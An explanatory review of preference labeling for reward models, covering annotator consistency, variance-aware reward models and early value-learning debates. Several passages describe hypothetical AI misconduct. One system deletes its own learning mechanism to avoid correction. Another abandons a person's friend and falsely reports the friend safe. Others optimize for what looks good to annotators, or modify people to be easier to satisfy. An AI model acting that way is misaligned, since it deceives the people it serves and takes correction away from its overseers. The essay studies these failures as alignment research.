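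The ranges also showed that the dataset mixed two standards. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness labels and 77% when it trained on harmlessness labels, but only 53% when it trained on both. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that the labels mix standards, but it wouldn't identify them. The researchers could interpret the drop only because they already knew what the two standards were.

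### Helpfulness and safety in one label

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, involves a similar mixture, though its labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. It has about 64,000 requests with four AI answers each. GPT-4 scored the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), developers then reduced the scores to pairs by labeling the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". The label is therefore the same whether GPT-4 gave the two answers similar scores or very different ones.

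*Helpful or Safe?*, an ICML conference study, examines whether UltraFeedback's labels reflect a general notion of quality or a particular trade-off between values. It re-scored 500 random pairs of answers with three reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with UltraFeedback's label on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A model that scored only safety agreed on 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large from 50% about 3% of the time.

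The study concludes that the labels are consistent with a trade-off that favors helpfulness. The numbers fit this, but 45.2% is also close to what one would see if the labels had nothing to do with safety. Many ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe, raise no safety issue, and a safety model's choice between two harmless answers means little. A stronger test would use only pairs in which one answer is clearly more helpful and the other clearly safer.

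According to the study, reducing the scores to a single label forced a choice between values. But none of GPT-4's four scores was for safety, so keeping all four would not have provided a separate judgment of it. Whoever wrote the scoring instructions had left safety out before GPT-4 read any answers.

Other developers keep helpfulness and safety separate. *CleanRM* (2026) uses the dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in more than 30,000 dialogues. The project with the Llama 3 reward model also trained a second model for safety, using labels from expert annotators. A developer with two scores still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, but can change that decision without collecting new labels, as a hospital can change its cut-off for pneumonia.

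### When several answers are acceptable

A choice between two answers also doesn't show whether the annotator liked both of them or neither. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking people to judge each answer separately. The researchers wrote prompts based on Malaysian online discussions and had three language models answer each one. For each of 107 prompts, three of the twenty Malaysian participants judged each answer as acceptable or not, and they could accept any number of answers.

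Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the three judges. For 44 prompts (41%), no single answer had the most support. Chua and colleagues argue that training toward one winner would discard other answers that also have majority support. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

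The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have won a majority about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The figure therefore mostly reflects how often participants accepted answers, and it can't by itself show that they agreed on which ones were good. The acceptances needn't have been random, since some of the written reasons participants gave for their judgments were clearly thoughtful.

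Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. A reward model scores every answer, so two equally popular answers would get similar scores and both would stay in the data. But the scores can't show whether both answers are good. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. An even split between two excellent answers therefore looks the same as an even split between two terrible ones. Asking whether each answer is acceptable, instead of forcing a choice between them, reveals the difference.

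### Modeling the disagreement

One way to preserve disagreement is to learn several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a set of them in which the share that favors an answer matches the share of annotators who chose it. Another is to give each answer an average score and a spread, which represents how much people differ about it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use the formula

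P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where r is the average, s is the spread, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. A 70% preference can now mean a small difference in quality on which people mostly agree, or a large difference on which they disagree a lot.

Comparisons alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because multiplying every average and every spread by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, it is enough to also ask whether each answer is better than some low standard and whether it is better than some high one.

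Suppose the low and high standards are at −1 and 1, and half of all people rate each of two answers above the high standard. If 98% rate the first answer above the low standard but only 84% rate the second above it, both answers have an average rating of 1, but the first has a spread of 1 and the second a spread of 2. No number of forced choices could provide this information about strength of feeling.

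The method was tested on four datasets with several judgments per pair of answers. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for two of the datasets with an 8-billion-parameter base model. The last row covers three versions of the extra labels.

| Training method | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, share of votes | 72.6% | 87.1% |
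| Average and spread, comparisons only | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Average and spread, with extra labels | 80.7–83.1% | 87.6–88.8% |

Preserving the split votes helped in both columns, but it doesn't always help. A 1-billion-parameter base model scored 58.6% on MultiPref when trained on majority labels and only 44.7% when trained on vote shares. On PPE-P, another test, the extra labels improved the 8-billion-parameter model by at most 1.4 percentage points over Bradley–Terry training on vote shares.

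The extra labels came from models rather than people. An existing reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models scored every answer, and the researchers set the two standards at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The existing reward model gets 93.1% on RewardBench alone, so some of the improvement may come from copying a better judge. Copying explains the improvement less fully for the weaker DeepSeek model, which got 81.7% alone while the reward model that used its labels reached 83.1% on MultiPref. But one judge's score for an answer doesn't show how much people disagree about it. The method recovered the true spreads in a simulation where the researchers knew them, but it remains unclear whether the spreads in the real datasets measure how much people differ.

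The DeepSeek judges graded each answer on six qualities. The researchers combined the grades using fixed weights, including 25% each for instruction-following and factual correctness and 10% for safety. The people who compared answers for these datasets did not help choose the weights.

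## Do annotators hold the preferences they report?

Training a reward model on people's choices assumes that they preferred what they chose. But an annotator with no view about two answers usually still has to pick one. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, and they call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude.

### Opinions made while answering

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. The answers correlated only weakly on several political issues, and many people seemed to answer almost at random. Converse thought these people had no opinion on the issues and answered anyway.

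In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different problem when they asked people to choose between gambles and to price them. Many people chose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but put a higher price on the second. Neither method obviously reveals which gamble they really preferred.

Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A constructed preference still reflects something the person cares about, unlike a non-attitude. Someone who thinks of noise when choosing between two kettles and of price when rating them may well care about both. Such labels can therefore help a researcher recover values, as the middle claim requires, but only if the researcher can work out what the question made people think about.

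### Defending a choice nobody made

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test with 50 people doing ordinary preference labeling. They read a conversation, compared two AI answers side by side and picked the better one. The next page showed the chosen answer and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, it secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said they had selected it.

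Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice or were vague enough to fit either answer.

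The experiment is evidence against relying on written justifications, which some researchers use to infer the values behind a label, but it doesn't show that participants had no real preference when they first chose. A person can have a good reason for picking an answer and forget it a minute later, especially after reading many unfamiliar texts. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting, since nine who pointed out none during the task described the trick afterwards.

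### Asking the same person twice

A more direct check, called test-retest, is to ask the same question again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

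The 68% is compatible with two very different situations. If we ignore ties, people might lean towards one answer in every pair and pick it 80% of the time, which gives

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Or they might have a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

In the first case every label is weak evidence of a preference, and in the second most labels are non-attitudes. A third round of labeling wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both predict three identical answers 52% of the time. With four rounds, the first case predicts identical answers 41% of the time and the second 44%, so telling them apart would take a lot of data.

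Answers can also change because annotators learn. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective 250 texts were and later rated them again. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores, probably because they had developed a more similar understanding of the scale. One practitioner whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed likewise said that coding data changes a person's understanding of what they are coding.

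### Four kinds of response

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They divide annotators' responses into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. Each row gives one person's scores for the same answer.

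| Kind of response | Example | Main check | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Ask again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in different words | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | Change the order, and look for high scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
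| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | See whether answers are stable and fit the person's related views and choices | Train on it |

An annotator can pass these checks even if their labels don't record the right preference. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both will be consistent, and finding the difference requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups. An annotator who labels name-calling "offensive" only to follow the instructions would also pass.

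Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They relied on judgment, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is not very surprising that they classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

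The other seven non-attitudes were answers to factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. The sample therefore gives little support to the paper's warning that these problems are common in value judgments. It also contains only inconsistent answers, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from differences in the earlier conversation. The researchers matched the user's message, the reply and the model, but apparently not what came before them. One person scored the same reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" at 100 in one conversation and 50 in another. If the advice was better in one conversation than in the other, a stable preference could explain the difference.

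### What counts as inconsistent?

The 44 cases came from a broader search for similar prompts that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. Ratings differed by that much in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Some of these differences may be reasonable.

In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical AI answers. The other 71 don't show inconsistency, because a person can consistently give different scores to different answers.

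The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 annotators and just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these pairs equivalent, but thought that one prompt was clearly more harmful in each of the other four. In a pair about cruelty to a cat, for example, one prompt asked for more graphic detail. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who rated the worse prompt at least 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

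The three equivalent pairs are a better test of whether wording matters. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Two of the prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one mentioning ignoring alarms and the other asking for maximum power. One annotator rated them 100 and 0. But their average ratings also differed by about 15 points, so many people may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

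### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line, and left out the half of all annotators whose inconsistency was above the median. The appendix reports 17 flipped verdicts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but it doesn't give the total number of prompts. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the combined 28 is 18.6% of about 150, so the percentage may include both kinds of flip.

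The consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half did. Leaving out the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. More inconsistent annotators tended to give lower average harm ratings (correlation −0.65).

This analysis measured inconsistency without asking anyone the same question twice. The researchers used three language models to sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they then divided the variance (spread) of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1.

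If an annotator rates almost everything as very harmful, their ratings can't vary much within a theme. Suppose a theme contains three mild and three severe prompts. A strict annotator who gives all six 100 has a variance of 0, while a more lenient one who gives the mild prompts 20 and the severe ones 100 has a variance of 1,920.

Dividing by each person's usual spread only partly corrects for this. Suppose both annotators rate a fifth of the dataset 0 because it is harmless. The strict one rates everything else 100, so the overall variance is 1,600 and the ratio is 0. The lenient one rates half of the rest 20 and half 100, so the overall variance is 1,856 and the ratio is about 1. By this measure the lenient annotator has hardly any preferences, even if each annotator would repeat their own ratings exactly next month.

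This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, though the published figures don't show how much. To find out, researchers could repeat the same prompts and compare annotators with similar average ratings. A developer who filters annotators by this ratio to improve data quality may be removing people who distinguish between mild and severe harm, and making the system stricter.

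### Would better statistics solve the problem?

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that the annotators weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports a separate experiment that supports this. People labeled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labeled them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 who passed every attention check gave the same answer 74.5% of the time.

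Another objection is that inconsistencies average out over many labels. In the same experiment, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts, so voting helped. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging doesn't reliably remove errors that many people share, such as reactions to a particular wording.

Wu tested the effect of random errors by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" labels before training reward models. With 10% of labels swapped, a small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the average gap between its scores for the two answers, and swapping 32.6% halved a larger model's gap. The reward model formula predicts some shrinkage. If 90% of choices favor an answer, the ideal gap is 2.20. Swapping 16% of the labels at random leaves 77% in its favor and reduces the ideal gap to 1.22, but the same answer still scores higher.

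Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage. But Wu reversed all of these labels, while someone with no preference between two answers would presumably pick each about half the time. The result is therefore a better guide to what a shared bias on close calls could do than to the effects of having no preference.

More flexible statistical models might also account for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment. A model with extra terms for noise could still treat a non-attitude as a weak preference. They estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 labeling job as a check would add $250 to the cost.

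They concede that they don't know how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished models. They also haven't shown that filtering or reweighting annotators produces better reward models. Even without such a result, there is a strong case for repeating some questions, because it costs little and gives developers information they now lack, but the case for discarding people's answers is much weaker.

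### Are factual labels more stable?

Labels about facts might change less than labels about taste or offense. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea by asking 16 people to repeat four labeling tasks after two weeks.

| Task | Possible labels | Same answer after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% |
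| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 72.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% |

Annotators' answers were not clearly more stable on the two tasks about language than on the two about offense and sentiment. The only statistically significant difference was between sentiment and reference, and annotators are more likely to repeat an answer by chance when they have two options than when they have three. The researchers had also chosen 50 examples per task on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the results provide little evidence about easy cases, and none of the tasks was as simple as deciding whether a photograph shows a fountain.

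Judgments of similarity were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators compared AI answers on a five-point scale and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But one point is a quarter of that scale, so a rating could move proportionally further than the 15 points that counted as inconsistent in PRISM.

An annotator's consistency probably depends more on the question they answer than on whether the text is about facts. One person in PRISM twice scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, giving it 89 and 15. If asked whether the explanation was correct, the same person might have said yes both times.

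Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found a similar contrast within one task. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work weeks to months later. Chance-corrected agreement between the two attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on their roles. The expert had invented the seven roles, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes. However, the study had only one reader, and neither the boundaries nor the roles had a correct answer.

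These studies therefore provide some evidence that simpler, more descriptive questions get more consistent answers, but they don't establish this for plain factual labels in general.

### When the work changes the annotator

A repeat test can miss a change that affects an annotator both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under lasting strain, perhaps from reading about abuse or suicide, may start to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately. If enough annotators shift this way, the reward model will learn to favor such answers.

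If 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47% (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03). Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this shift.

Shared working conditions can also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as

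1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

independent annotators.

All these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements of whether strain changes preference labels, and most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation. They propose a hypothesis and an audit that would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how quickly and strongly the replies offer comfort.

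The audit would examine finished models rather than annotators, so even a clear result couldn't establish that strain was the cause, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. A model might comfort people quickly because its developer wanted it to. Identifying strain as the cause would take records of what annotators had read and chosen, or a controlled experiment. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) has people label the same texts before and after the main job, a design researchers could adapt. If some annotators worked on distressing material in between and others on neutral material, comparing the two groups could separate the effect of strain from that of practice.

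## Can a model learn from labels what people would want in new cases, and act on it?

Annotators judge only the examples in the dataset, even if they would give the same answers next month. A system that acts on its own will meet situations that nobody labeled, and a capable one will create some of them. Since the early 2000s, researchers have argued about whether a system could infer from labels what people would want in such situations, which the middle claim requires, and whether it would then act accordingly, which is the strong claim. The argument started with a plan to base a machine's values on a happiness classifier.

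### A machine that recognizes happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed giving intelligent machines emotions, above all love for all humans, in the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He argued that laws could not control a machine much more intelligent than people, because laws are ambiguous and the machine might search them for loopholes. Designers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more intelligent machines, as the standard for rewarding or punishing their behavior.

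The first step is close to ordinary labeling, since somebody has to supply examples of happy and unhappy people. The second step adds a system that chooses actions based on the classifier's output, which the kettle classifier lacked.

In his column, Hibbard warns against maximizing average happiness. If four people have a happiness of 8 and a fifth has 3, the average is 7, and the death of the fifth person raises it to 8. He recommends following the example of a mother's love instead, because a mother values each child and gives her attention to whichever one needs it.

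### Many concepts fit the same labels

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, circulated a draft book chapter criticizing this plan. He asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. After a long argument by email, he set out his reasoning in full in *Magical Categories* (2008).

Suppose the training data contain three smiles, labeled positive, and eight other pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labeled negative. Years later the system encounters a molecular smiley face. The labels give no basis for choosing between a concept that covers only smiling people and one that covers anything shaped like a smile, because both fit all eleven pictures. Yudkowsky compares labels to a shadow cast by the intelligence and preferences people use to choose them, since many other ways of sorting the pictures would produce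 the same labels.

Many concepts can fit the same labels, even when the pictures are tiny. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of two by two pixels. A concept is any way of answering yes or no for each picture, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. After people have labeled ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 concepts still fit the labels. For each of the six unlabeled pictures, the answer is yes under 32 of these concepts and no under the other 32. At 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to that number.

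Labels alone therefore never determine the answer in an unlabeled case. A learner also needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some concepts to others. But the enormous number of concepts that fit the labels doesn't mean the bias will be a bad one. Just as many concepts fit any set of cat photographs, and image classifiers still recognize new cats. Counting concepts is therefore not enough to show that a machine can't learn what a smile is.

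Yudkowsky expects more trouble with smiles because what counts as a smile depends on what people want the concept for. Someone sorting paintings would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile, but someone deciding what a superintelligent machine should produce would not count a tiny sculpture of one. People make this adjustment without noticing it, and may not think to include an example that would teach it to a machine.

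Ordinary testing can miss such a gap. Yudkowsky retells an old story about US Army researchers who trained a network to find camouflaged tanks. It classified all their held-back photographs correctly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it, because every tank in the researchers' collection had been photographed on a cloudy day. Yudkowsky couldn't find the story's origin and doesn't vouch for it. In a documented case, ImageNet models learned to identify the search term that had probably produced a photograph. They also seemed to succeed until researchers checked what else was in the pictures.

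Some new cases raise considerations that did not affect any earlier label. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute in the United States. A machine could not use pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece to learn whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody labeling those pictures would have needed to think about a person who was still breathing but had lost much of her brain. The annotators might disagree about Schiavo, or might have no view until they had argued about it.

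The essay also considers a machine that learned the concept of a smile perfectly. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it could wire human faces into permanent smiles. This failure differs from the one with molecular smiley faces because the machine would classify every face correctly. The designers would have chosen to label smiles, which ordinarily accompany happiness but can occur without it.

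### Hibbard's replies

In a June 5, 2006 email, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard objected to the smiley-face example, arguing that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person.

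Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from putting them in different categories. A cook can tell a cherry tomato from a beefsteak tomato and still calls both tomatoes. A superintelligence would notice every difference between a molecular smiley face and a human smile, but more intelligence would not by itself determine whether those differences should count.

Hibbard (2006) gave a better reply in a later email, dated June 15. He argued that people rely on each other to classify things in roughly the same way, and that they agree almost unanimously that a smiley face isn't a human being. A sufficiently intelligent machine could learn this consensus too, provided that it was rewarded for agreeing with people about categories. This seems right for familiar words and clear cases. But the condition is harder to meet than it looks, because such a reward encourages the machine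 to produce agreement by any means available.

That matters for the design Hibbard proposed in 2004 to replace hard-wired recognition. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognized. Another set would learn how to behave, with happiness as the reward. Hibbard thought continued learning was safer because people might change, perhaps even in physical form. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine might manufacture things that it took for programmers and that said "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

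Hibbard continued to revise the theory, proposing in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent's utility function should refer to its learned model of the environment. Unlike a classifier that rates only the picture, such an agent could in principle give no credit for a video of a happy person if its model included the screen and showed that nobody was behind it.

A year later, Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This was not the mistake Yudkowsky had described, and Hibbard still rejected the claim about smiling faces and called it moot. Soares reports that Hibbard acknowledged that the machine would build cheap robots imitating happiness, but Hibbard's note concedes the modification problem instead. That problem is in some ways more troubling, because the modified people might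 really be satisfied with their lives, so better recognition of satisfaction would not stop the machine from modifying them.

### When the labels run out

In his discussion of value learning, Soares considers training data that give high ratings to scenes of real happiness and low ratings to scenes of real suffering. The simplest rule that fits the data may be that human-shaped things are valuable when they say they are happy, and a human-shaped robot could satisfy that rule. One low rating for a robot that imitates happiness would rule this out, but the people preparing the data may never think to include it because the distinction between real and imitated happiness seems too obvious to mention.

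The system could ask people about features that never varied in its training data, but there are a great many of them. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. To avoid this, the system would need to know which questions matter before it had learned what people care about.

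Labels can also lose their meaning when the system's model of the world changes. Soares gives the example of programmers who want a system to make diamond. They label possible outcomes by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write code that finds the atoms in the system's model. Later the system learns nuclear physics and replaces the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons. The code now finds no carbon, so the system rates every likely outcome as equally worthless. Its actions would then depend on the remote possibility that carbon atoms are fundamental after all, because they could change the ratings only in that case.

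Every one of those labels was correct, but the connection between the labels and the things they referred to broke because the system had learned something true. Soares suggests that a system could infer what a label had described and look for the same thing in its new model, but in 2015 he did not know how to make this precise. "Person" and "happiness" would presumably be harder to carry over than "carbon", which we at least know means an atom with six protons in its nucleus.

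A third difficulty is that a system may prevent its own correction. Suppose it rates a world full of happy-looking robots at 100 and a world of contented people at 60. It predicts that further labels would reverse these ratings and lead it to create the second world. By its current ratings, continuing to learn leads to an outcome worth 60, while deleting its learning mechanism leads to one worth 100. If it always takes the highest-rated action available, it deletes the mechanism.

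A value learner of the kind Dewey proposed might avoid this trap. It would treat its current ratings as uncertain estimates, so it would predict that ratings based on more evidence would be better. This depends on the designers having correctly specified what counts as evidence, and the system could still have an incentive to control which evidence it received. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this problem because it has no actions to rate. The problem arises only when someone builds the other parts of a value learner around the classifier.

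### What language models changed

None of these writers had a system that could discuss its own categories in English. Anyone can now describe the molecular smiley faces to a chatbot and ask whether they would make people happy, and it will explain why they wouldn't. It will also rank brains well above wind patterns in importance to human happiness.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some people in AI safety argued that the field should revise its view of how hard alignment is. They said earlier writers had thought it difficult both to specify a function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would and to build a system that pursues what the function rates highly. GPT-4 seemed close to accomplishing the first task, since developers could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. This easy access matters because a system might contain accurate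 knowledge of human values in a form that nobody could extract or use.

*Magical Categories* gives this argument some support. Yudkowsky wrote there that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". He also ridiculed the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Language models trained on game records can now play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a neural network to evaluate positions. So at least some "magical categories" can be learned from examples.

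Yudkowsky has replied that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The older texts support this. In the 2006 emails he had already granted that a superintelligence could distinguish the smileys from the smiles, and Soares argued in 2015 that a system able to understand human intentions would not automatically pursue them. The early writing therefore covers both the difficulty of learning what people want and the difficulty of getting a system to act on it. Language models are good evidence that the first is smaller than it appeared, at least where ordinary people would agree about an outcome.

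A skeptic can grant all this and still doubt that it is useful, since a program could also phone a random stranger before every decision and ask what was right, and nobody would consider that a solution. A language model might be more useful than the stranger, who can't follow a complicated plan and answer questions about every step, because a system might be able to consult the model throughout its reasoning. But the model's judgment only helps if it controls what the system does and stays reliable when the system searches for plans the model would approve.

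A language model gets much of this knowledge before any annotator compares two answers, by training on an enormous amount of text in which people argue, complain, apologize and give reasons. Labels then mostly have to indicate which of many concepts the developer has in mind. If a model had already narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 equally plausible concepts, and each label ruled out half of those remaining, ten labels would be enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A learner that started from every possible concept would need a label for every possible input.

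Experiments on a simple concept fit this view. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful style. People picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. Human judges then compared new continuations from two models, one trained on 5,000 such choices and the other on 20,000, and preferred those from the first model 48% of the time. Four times as much labeling made almost no difference, perhaps because GPT-2 had already learned most of what there was to learn about cheerful language.

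However, ten well-chosen labels can't separate two concepts that agree on all ten. One troublesome pair is what is good and what looks good to the annotator. Suppose annotators mark 1,000 scenes as happy or unhappy and get 20 wrong because the people in them are acting. A model that gave 98% probability to the true answer for every scene would have a total loss of about 98 on the recorded labels. A model that predicted how each scene looks to annotators could have a loss close to zero. Training therefore favors the second model, and does so more strongly with more labels of the same kind.

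Soares gives the example of a person who asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could do it, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use what it saved to improve the person's life, and report that the friend is safe. The person would rate the second option higher as long as they believed the report. To teach a system what the person really wants, someone would have to find out what happened to the friend before assigning the label.

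### When a value and a style point the same way

Knowledge of human values is of limited use to a model that infers the wrong value from a person's choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested for this error with the Deep Value Benchmark, in which a user's past choices fit both a value and a superficial trait. The values include duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. The traits are matters of style, and crowdworkers helped select ones that most people would consider shallow and neutral.

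In one example, a user chooses between AI tools for analyzing contracts. The preferred tool always tries to avoid harming the people involved and also adapts to its user. The rejected tool always corrects its past errors and never adapts. The test question swaps which tool adapts, so the tool that avoids harm never adapts and the tool that corrects errors does. A model that has identified avoiding harm as the value behind the user's choice will predict that the user chooses the tool that avoids harm.

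The models averaged 30%, well below the 50% expected by chance, and this barely changed with the number of earlier choices they saw. That is unsurprising, because every additional choice was ambiguous in the same way.

The researchers also tried one prompt that asked the model to reason step by step before answering and another that explicitly told it to generalize from the deeper value. The table gives the percentage of predictions that followed the value.

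| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to use the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| All nine models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

The result in the last column is the most worrying. With an ordinary prompt, a model that follows the style hasn't made a logical mistake, because the value explains the data no better than the style does. Following the style is a mistake once the prompt asks for the value, but the models still did so about two thirds of the time. Reasoning step by step made the results worse, apparently because the models' reasoning often mentioned the superficial traits.

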